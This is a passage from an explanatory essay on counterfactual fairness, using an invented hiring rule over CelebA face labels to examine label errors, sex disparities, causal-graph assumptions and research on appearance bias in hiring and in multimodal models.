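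Among the 1,000 invented applicants, about 43 of the 220 recorded hires would be wrong. At least 87 of the 780 recorded rejections would be wrong too, mostly because of missed pointy noses. A classifier that reproduced the derived label perfectly would score 100 percent on the test set, but the manager's rule, applied to the evaluators' labels, would reverse its decisions for at least 13 percent of applicants.

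Label errors also change the size of the bias, except for errors in Attractive, which plays no part in the rule's effect. That effect is the share of people who have a pointy nose and don't wear both makeup and lipstick. Errors in the nose label can change it a great deal. Suppose the 720 applicants without a recorded pointy nose wear both makeup and lipstick as often as the other 280. Changing 6 percent of the "yes" nose labels and 28 percent of the "no" labels, the error rates the evaluators found, would then raise the number of pointy noses from 280 to about 465 and the effect from 15 points to about 25.

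A labeller who overlooks subtle makeup probably overlooks the lipstick too, which violates the formula's assumption that errors are independent. Shared mistakes like this make an AND more reliable than the formula predicts and an OR less reliable, because the OR's two inputs are more likely to be wrong together.

### What the Attractive label records

Calling an Attractive label wrong is convenient for the calculation but not quite accurate. Whether a person is wearing lipstick is a matter of fact, even if the photograph makes it hard to tell, but attractiveness is a matter of taste. The evaluators who rejected 26 percent of the faces CelebA labels attractive had different tastes from the annotators. Park and He therefore treat the label as a socially constructed judgement by the annotators, with no objective truth behind it.

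They also found signs that the standards for this judgement differ between women and men. They grouped CelebA's other attributes into seven bundles, each made up of attributes that tend to occur together. One combines youth, makeup, jewellery and smiling, and another combines facial hair, grey hair, a double chin and neckties. Among women, the estimated chance of being labelled Attractive was 75 percent for faces closest to the first bundle and 6 percent for those closest to the second. Among men, the figures were 28 and 10 percent. Few women's faces are closest to the second bundle, so the size of the drop for women is uncertain, and all of these results are associations. Still, a manager who relies on this label probably also penalises signs of age, and more severely for women.

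An intervention on Attractive therefore changes the judgement of a face without changing the face. The two annotators in Wu and colleagues' experiment gave opposite judgements on more than a third of the images. Setting Attractive to 0 inside a classifier corresponds to having a labeller with different taste judge the same applicant, rather than to any particular change in the applicant's appearance. To produce that change in a photograph, someone would have to choose among adding wrinkles, adding weight, removing makeup and many other edits, and the hiring decision could depend on the choice.

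How the Attractive label was made also limits which causal graphs make sense. The labellers saw finished photographs, so their judgements can't have caused the makeup. In the invented crowd, an arrow from Attractive to Heavy Makeup raised the effect of attractiveness to 17 points. In CelebA, that arrow would have to start from a different variable, how attractive the celebrity's employers and audience find them, which the dataset doesn't record.

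If one worker filled in all forty labels for a face, the worker's judgment of its attractiveness may have influenced the others, perhaps including Pointy Nose. Attractive would then also affect Should be Hired through Pointy Nose, even with Qualified held fixed. There is no direct evidence that this happened, but we can't rule it out from the published description of the labelling.

### Hiring rates for men and women

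The hiring rule does not use sex as an input, but the inputs it does use are distributed very unevenly between women and men. Rajabi, Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues (2022), in *Through a fair looking-glass*, report that 67.9 percent of the faces not labelled Male in their training set are labelled Attractive, compared with 27.9 percent of those labelled Male. "Women" and "men" here mean these two groups. The Male label records how someone looked to a labeller, not their biological sex or how they identify.

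The corresponding rates for the other traits can be estimated from published figures. Rajabi and colleagues' figures, combined with the share of attractive faces in Park and He's test images, imply that about 42 percent of CelebA's faces are labelled Male. Park and He report correlations with Male of −0.667 for Heavy Makeup and −0.789 for Wearing Lipstick. *Implicit Diversity in Image Summarization* gives the share of women among the faces with each label, which is 76 percent for Pointy Nose.

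| Label | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Attractive | 68% | 28% |
| Wearing Lipstick | about 81% | about 1% |
| Heavy Makeup | about 66% | under 1% |
| Pointy Nose | about 36% | about 16% |

Nearly everyone with heavy makeup also wears lipstick, so about 65 percent of women and almost no men satisfy the manager that way. The hiring rate also depends on how often the traits occur together in the same face, which these totals don't show. If the traits are unrelated within each sex, the manager hires about 32 percent of women and 4 percent of men. If makeup and attractiveness overlap as much as possible among women, the rate for women falls to about 24 percent, still far above the rate for men. De Felice and colleagues don't report the exact numbers, but anyone with the label file could count them with a few lines of code.

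The next table compares the manager's rule with three ways of removing the effect of attractiveness. Except in the rows for a fixed Qualified, the results again depend on the assumption that the traits are unrelated within each sex.

| Policy | Women hired | Men hired | Effect of Attractive |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manager's rule | 32% | 4% | about 14 points |
| Qualified fixed at 1 | 36% | 16% | 0 |
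| Qualified fixed at 0 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Only makeup with lipstick counts as Qualified | 23% | 0% | 0 |

Fixing Qualified at 1 helps men most, roughly quadrupling their hiring rate, but women are still hired more than twice as often because more of them have the Pointy Nose label. Fixing Qualified at 0 removes the gap because nobody is hired. The last policy excludes almost every man, including the few whom the biased manager would have hired for their looks.

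The 14 points in the first row are a rough estimate of the rule's own effect on the real dataset, a figure missing from the published table. The effect is about 13 points for women and 16 for men, because makeup and lipstick protect many women from the manager's bias. The overall effect depends on how often women with pointy noses wear makeup, but it can't exceed the share of faces with a pointy nose, about 28 percent. The stochastic CBM's starting effect of 30.9 points exceeds that limit, although its margin of error extends below it. The excess may arise because setting Attractive in that model also changes its prediction of whether the nose is pointy.

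Even the 20-point gap that remains when Qualified is fixed at 1 may not come entirely from noses. Ramaswamy and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Attribute Classification through Latent Space De-biasing*, inspected CelebA's labels and classed some attributes, including Attractive and Pointy Nose, as "gender-dependent". Rajabi and colleagues, who reuse the grouping, take this to mean that labellers assigned these attributes partly according to the person's perceived gender. If a labeller would call a nose pointy on a woman but not on a man, the job requirement depends on sex. Fixing Qualified at 1 would then satisfy counterfactual fairness for attractiveness but violate it for sex.

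A trained classifier can add a dependence between attributes that the label rates don't show. *Attention IoU* (Serianni, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared the image regions that a classifier uses for different attributes. Blond Hair and Wavy Hair have similar correlations with Male in CelebA's labels, but Blond Hair's regions overlapped more with Male's than Wavy Hair's did. This suggests that the classifier was partly using gendered facial features to predict hair colour. But the overlap shows only which regions the classifier used, and two attributes can depend on different details in the same region. A similar comparison for Pointy Nose and Male would be useful in the hiring test, where Pointy Nose determines who gets the role once Qualified is fixed at 1.

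## What an invented hiring rule says about real discrimination

Even with perfect labels, the manager's rule would be much easier to audit than a real employer's decisions. A tester knows the complete causal graph of the decision and the exact outcome for every combination of traits. There are no hidden common causes, and the bias follows a single path, which the tester can cut at a labelled variable, Qualified. De Felice and colleagues knew all of this because they wrote the rule. Someone auditing a real hiring process would have to establish each point separately.

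### When the scenario's assumptions fail

Makeup may bias the hiring decision through the nose as well as through Qualified, because it can change how a nose looks. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) includes this influence in a causal model of CelebA faces. Makeup's estimated effect on a classifier's attractiveness prediction was larger with the influence than without it. In the hiring scenario, if 40 of the thousand invented applicants had noses that look pointy only with heavy makeup, then makeup would still raise the hiring rate by 4 points with Qualified fixed at 1, but a tester who relied on the original five arrows would report no effect.

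Hidden common causes can make a fair manager look biased. Suppose 200 of 1,000 applicants have an agent, who gets them good photographs and also recommends them to the manager. Of these 200, 160 look attractive, compared with 340 of the other 800. The manager ignores looks and hires half of the agent's clients and a tenth of everyone else. As a result, the manager hires 22.8 percent of the attractive applicants and 13.2 percent of the others. A classifier that learned from these decisions and knew only whether each applicant was attractive would show an effect of almost 10 points. That would correctly describe how the classifier uses attractiveness, but it would not show that the manager did the same.

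Real managers are also less consistent than a rule. Suppose a manager hires 60 percent of a group of applicants when they look attractive but would hire only 40 percent of them if they didn't. The average effect is 20 points, but the share of applicants whose outcome depends on their looks could be anywhere from 20 to 100 percent. At 20 percent, looking attractive never hurts an applicant, while at 100 percent it gets the job for 60 percent of them and loses it for the other 40 percent. Counterfactual fairness is a requirement about individuals, but even a perfect experiment on averages couldn't distinguish these cases.

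Finally, personnel files don't record whether an applicant suits the manager's taste. The closest measure is usually an interview score, which mixes taste with a judgement of ability. Giving everyone the same score would remove the bias, but also the judgement of ability.

### What a partly known graph still guarantees

The remaining assumption is that the tester knows the whole causal graph. Data often leave the direction of some arrows open, and *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph* handles this by considering every graph that fits the data and the available background knowledge. A predictor is counterfactually fair, whichever graph is true, if it uses only traits that don't descend from the sensitive attribute in any of these graphs. It may be less accurate, because the designer also has to drop traits that descend from the attribute in only some of the graphs, and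 these may be harmless. If the designer knows that nothing else in the graph causes the sensitive attribute, they can achieve counterfactual fairness as if the whole graph were known.

Sex plausibly meets that condition, because nothing else in a photograph causes it. Attractiveness doesn't, because makeup, hair and age can affect it. But attractiveness may have few effects on the other labels, since the labellers judged finished photographs. If so, a predictor could use makeup and lipstick, even rejecting everyone without makeup, and still be counterfactually fair with respect to attractiveness.

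These guarantees assume no hidden common causes and that the way people entered the dataset hasn't distorted it. CelebA probably violates the second assumption because it contains only celebrities. If good looks and a famous family both help people become famous, celebrities without famous families will tend to be better looking than those with them, even if the two traits are unrelated in the general population.

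The method in Chikahara's *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (2026) requires less knowledge of the graph and aims for a weaker kind of fairness. The user sorts the variables into clusters, and an algorithm estimates the arrows between clusters but not those inside them. For the film role, the clusters might be cosmetics, bone structure and expression. This takes far fewer statistical tests than learning the full graph, which leaves fewer chances for error. Several graphs may still fit, and each may require the designer to adjust for different variables. The method lists the possible sets of variables and penalises the model for the worst unfairness found with any of them.

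The goal is interventional fairness. If A is the sensitive attribute and X is a trait that the employer may legitimately use, the criterion is

$$\Pr[\hat{Y} = y \mid do(A = a),\, do(X = x)] = \Pr[\hat{Y} = y \mid do(A = a'),\, do(X = x)]$$

In Chikahara's example of hiring for physically demanding work, A stands for gender and nationality, and X stands for scores on physical tests. For the film role, X would be the pointy nose. The criterion compares whole populations, so one person's gain can cancel out another's loss. Chikahara also assumes that no two features share a hidden cause. An agent who paid for both a makeup artist and a flattering photographer would violate that assumption, because the agent's clients would tend to have both more makeup and a higher chance of the Attractive label.

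### Whether a social category can be switched

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) argue in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* that social categories violate modularity, the assumption behind do-interventions that one equation in a causal model can change while all the others stay the same. This objection would remain even if the tester had a complete graph.

In their first example, a modeller draws an arrow from being Catholic to attending Sunday Mass. By modularity, one could then make all Catholics attend a synagogue on Saturdays instead, without changing what "Catholic" means or any of its other effects. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reject this because Mass is part of what Catholicism is, not something that Catholicism causes. They call such a relation constitutive. Similarly, hydrogen atoms don't cause a molecule to be water, and removing one leaves something that isn't water. The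 objection is about the category, not about individual Catholics, who can skip Mass.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann make the same argument about sex, using graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university accepted 44 percent of male applicants and 35 percent of female applicants, largely because women applied more often to competitive departments. Within departments, women did about as well as men. The usual causal diagram has one arrow from sex to admission and another path through the choice of department. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that the association of mathematics with men is part of what sex means in our society, so "sex on its own" can't be separated from it. They would replace the causal diagram with a diagram of the practices and beliefs that make up the category, and then debate which ways of acting on them are wrong.

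In the manager's rule, lipstick counts the same on a man as on a woman. A real manager would probably react differently, because lipstick has a different social meaning on a man. A tester who switches Male and keeps the rest of the rule assumes there is no such difference.

In *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Andrew Smart ask what testers think race is when they imagine changing it. If race is a set of inherited physical features, one can imagine changing them, but Kasirzadeh and Smart consider this view scientifically outdated. Others deny that races exist, which leaves nothing to change. Social constructivists hold that history and power created racial categories, and it's unclear what it would mean to change one person's race apart from that history. Kasirzadeh and Smart suspect that counterfactual fairness depends on the physical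 view. They don't reject counterfactuals altogether, but they list ten questions for designers to answer before using them, including what justifies keeping almost everything else about a person fixed.

### Two replies to the objection

One reply is to change only how the decision-maker perceives a trait. In *Promises and Challenges of Causality for Ethical Machine Learning*, Rahmattalabi (2022) asks testers to specify when the perception occurs and what prompts it. In a well-known experiment, researchers measured racial discrimination by changing the names on résumés. Their result concerns what employers infer from a name, and changing the applicant's postcode might have produced a different result. Kasirzadeh and Smart reject this reply because people disagree about what it is to perceive race.

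The reply works better for an image classifier than for an employer, because the classifier receives only pixels. If editing a photograph changes the decision, the tester has shown that the classifier responds to the edit. The tester needs a theory of sex only to call that change an effect of sex.

Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2024), in *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse*, avoid the intervention altogether. They use backtracking counterfactuals, which leave every equation intact and trace a different outcome back to different background conditions. The person's race or sex stays as it is. Their main example is a hiring rule much like the film manager's:

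$$\hat{Y} = A \text{ OR } (X > 0)$$

A is 1 for members of the majority group, and X measures qualifications, which average 0 in both groups with a standard deviation of 1. Everyone in the majority gets an offer, but people in the minority need above-average qualifications. A minority applicant with X = −1 would have to gain at least one unit to get the offer that a majority applicant with the same score already gets. Among those who receive offers, average qualifications are 0 in the majority and about 0.8 in the minority. These comparisons show the unfairness without changing anyone's group.

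In the film scenario, face D would have needed both makeup and lipstick to get the role, while face C got it with neither. The approach also distinguishes the two ways of fixing Qualified, which the CaCE could not. When Qualified is fixed at 0, no change in background conditions would get anyone the role.

The tester still has to decide which conditions a person could have changed. Makeup is an easy case, but professional qualifications may depend on money and schooling, as Bynum and colleagues acknowledge. A rejected applicant may also want to know whether they would have been hired if they had belonged to another group, whereas backtracking shows what else they could have done to get the job.

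### How far the objection applies to attractiveness

Attractiveness seems easier to change than sex or race. *Beauty and the Bias* (Gulati, D'Incà and colleagues, 2025) used photographs of 462 people before and after a beauty filter. Human raters found 96.1 percent of the faces more attractive with the filter and none less attractive. The filter did this without moving anyone into a different social group. Attractive people also lack the kind of shared institutions that Catholics have, so the objection about constitutive relations is weaker for attractiveness.

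Youth and makeup may be part of what CelebA's labellers meant by Attractive, rather than separate causes of it. The beauty filter also made people look younger, and Gulati and colleagues suggest that it may make faces from different racial groups look more alike. The filter therefore doesn't isolate attractiveness from other sensitive traits.

Attractiveness also depends on who is looking. *Beauty is in the AI of the beholder* (Grandas, Cely-Acosta and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies that attribute about 60 percent of the variation in ratings to shared taste and 40 percent to individual taste. Two managers who both prefer attractive applicants could therefore favour different people. A tester can still find out how a particular filter changes a particular decision, which is a clearer question than what would happen if the person were attractive.

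### When every decision-maker prefers a policy that fails the test

Even with the right graph and a meaningful counterfactual, enforcing counterfactual fairness can have bad results. In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) consider a college with limited places. The people judging its admissions policy all want students to graduate, and they differ only in how much they value admitting students from a disadvantaged racial group. A policy is strongly Pareto dominated if they would all prefer another policy within the same limit. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that for almost every distribution of applicants, in a precise mathematical sense, every counterfactually fair policy is strongly Pareto dominated.

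In a simulation of 100,000 college applicants, race affects educational opportunities, which affect test scores. The college sees only race and test scores, and the only counterfactually fair admissions policy is a lottery. An applicant with the highest chance of admission could have had any score if their race had been different. Counterfactual fairness requires the average chance of admission over those possible scores to equal that highest chance, which is possible only if every score gives the same chance.

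A smaller invented example shows the downside. Two groups have 100 applicants each, and a college has 100 places. Well-prepared students have a 90 percent chance of graduating, and the others 30 percent. The advantaged group has 60 well-prepared students, and the disadvantaged group 40.

| | Lottery (on average) | Alternative policy |
|---|---|---|
| Advantaged students admitted | 30 well prepared, 20 others | 48 well prepared |
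| Disadvantaged students admitted | 20 well prepared, 30 others | 40 well prepared, 12 others |
| Total from the disadvantaged group | 50 | 52 |
| Expected graduates | 60 | about 83 |

The alternative produces more graduates and admits more disadvantaged students, so everyone who judges the policy by those results prefers it. The less prepared students in the advantaged group would not prefer it, because their chance of admission falls from 50 percent to zero. The theorem also doesn't cover people who value equal treatment for its own sake, and valuing it that way is the main reason to want counterfactual fairness.

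The lottery result depends on race affecting some people's scores more than others'. If race lowered every disadvantaged student's score by the same amount, the college could lower that group's threshold to match and still be counterfactually fair. Nilforoshan and colleagues think such uniform effects are rare. The general theorem also assumes that the value of admitting applicants varies continuously, which isn't true of the small example above or the hiring scenario, where a nose is either pointy or not.

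The conflict doesn't arise for the film role because attractiveness has no effect on the only qualification, so removing the bias need not harm the production. In real jobs, looks may affect qualifications. For instance, if teachers give attractive pupils more attention, those pupils may learn more. An employer who wanted to be counterfactually fair would then have to ignore or adjust for part of what they learned.

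### Evidence of appearance bias

As in the scenario, real employers favour attractive people. Gulati and colleagues cite studies in which attractive people seemed more qualified for jobs and received more promotions and higher pay. Part of the explanation is the halo effect, in which people assume that someone attractive is also intelligent or trustworthy. The film manager simply prefers attractive applicants, but an employer influenced by the halo effect may sincerely believe they are better at the job. The bias then acts through the employer's judgement of ability, which nobody would want to hold constant.

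*Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Dennison and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 570 American adults evaluated applicants for a job as a customer success associate. Participants first rated the same four candidates. They then saw more candidates with either unedited photographs, retouched photographs or AI-generated faces that people had rated as highly attractive. After that, they rated a later set of candidates, which was the same for everyone and used photographs of real people. Participants who had seen the generated faces rated this later set as less hireable and less trustworthy, and recommended fewer of them for interviews. Seeing retouched photographs had no such effect.

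The film manager's rule can't represent this kind of bias because it judges each applicant alone. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, point out that evaluations of predictive models commonly assume people can be judged separately in this way. They also warn that a test on applicants can miss unfairness in who gets to apply. If an agent keeps an actor out of all auditions because of their looks, that actor won't appear in the hiring data.

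Alvero and colleagues also scored faces with three automated measures of attractiveness, including one based on CelebA's labels, and found that the gender and race gaps depended on the measure. For AI-generated faces, women scored higher than men by 0.45 standard deviations on the CelebA measure and 0.92 on another, but men scored higher by 0.15 on the third. For photographs of real people, White faces scored higher than Black faces by only 0.03 on the CelebA measure, but by 0.23 and 0.38 on the other two. An audit that relied on CelebA's attractiveness labels could therefore miss a racial bias that another measure would reveal.

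Attractiveness also affects how multimodal models answer questions about images. Gulati and colleagues gave seven open models, all since superseded, the 462 faces with and without the beauty filter. For each face, the models chose between two descriptions, such as "confident" or "insecure", or between two occupations. The filter significantly changed the answers in an average of 83.8 percent of the 91 scenarios, according to the results table (the abstract gives 86.2 percent). The figure ranged from 79.1 to 90.1 percent across models. In the 33 scenarios that paired a good trait with a bad one, the average was 92.6 percent, and the change nearly always favoured the filtered face.

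These percentages are the share of scenarios with a detectable change, not the size of the changes, and no model was asked whether to hire someone. The study is more informative about how the bias varies between groups. The bias was stronger for women's faces than for men's in all seven models, and tended to be weaker for Asian and Black faces. But in the film scenario, attractiveness has a slightly larger estimated effect for men, so a method tuned on the invented rule might look for the bias in the wrong group.

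Real attractiveness also comes in degrees. Grandas and colleagues compared ratings of 102 photographs from GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok with those from 2,513 people. The models gave higher ratings than people did and used a narrower range, but ranked the faces in a similar order. All of the researchers are employed by or hold shares in Qoves, a company that sells personalised beauty advice. They did not test decisions, but a model that can rank faces this way could favour some of them slightly and others strongly. If each extra point on a seven-point scale raised the chance of being hired by 3 percentage points, moving a face from 3 to 5 would add 6 percentage points and moving it from 2 to 6 would add 12. Setting a yes-or-no Attractive label to 1 doesn't specify how far the face moves on that scale.

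Other tests go beyond the face and the yes-or-no decision. In *Visual Persuasion* (2026), a model acts as a recruiter and chooses between two edited pictures of a job candidate. The edits can change the clothing, accessories and setting, but not the person's identity. In one task from Chen and colleagues, a model acts as a hiring manager and recommends an exact salary, so even a small bias could show up as a difference in dollars.

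### The case for testing on an invented rule

An invented rule is simple, but it gives the tester a known right answer, which real hiring records do not. Programmers use unit tests for the same reason. They run code on a small case with a known result, and a wrong output means the code has a fault. The case doesn't have to resemble the program's everyday use.

When Goyal and colleagues used coloured bars, the plain comparison found an influence of colour where there was none. The colour of the bars doesn't matter in itself, but the error was enough to show that the method was unreliable. Nilforoshan and colleagues used invented applicants to show how a causal fairness criterion can lead to a lottery. With real admissions data, critics could have replied that the causal graph was wrong.

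The film scenario also shows that fixing one concept does not reliably remove bias from a flat model. If this method fails when the bias has only one path and the tester knows exactly where to cut it, there's little reason to trust it on an employer's records. Success is weaker evidence, because it may depend on the assumptions that made the test easy.

Researchers could find out by breaking those assumptions one at a time. If the manager decided by coin toss for a random tenth of the invented applicants, the correct effect of attractiveness would fall from 15 points to 13.5. If the Qualified label were missing, the correct effect would still be 15, but the tester would have to find another way to block it. In the example with the agent, the correct effect is zero, and a method fails if it attributes the 10-point gap to the manager. Each version needs only a few more lines of code, and a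 method that passed them all would be a much better candidate for a trial on real applications.

Such a trial would still be necessary, because only an employer's own applicants and decisions can show which biases are present there. But it wouldn't settle every question. Mitchell and colleagues note that people who reject a system's overall goal won't accept the system just because it meets a mathematical definition of fairness. For example, a casting model could treat attractive and unattractive applicants alike and still reject most of them because of their nose shape.
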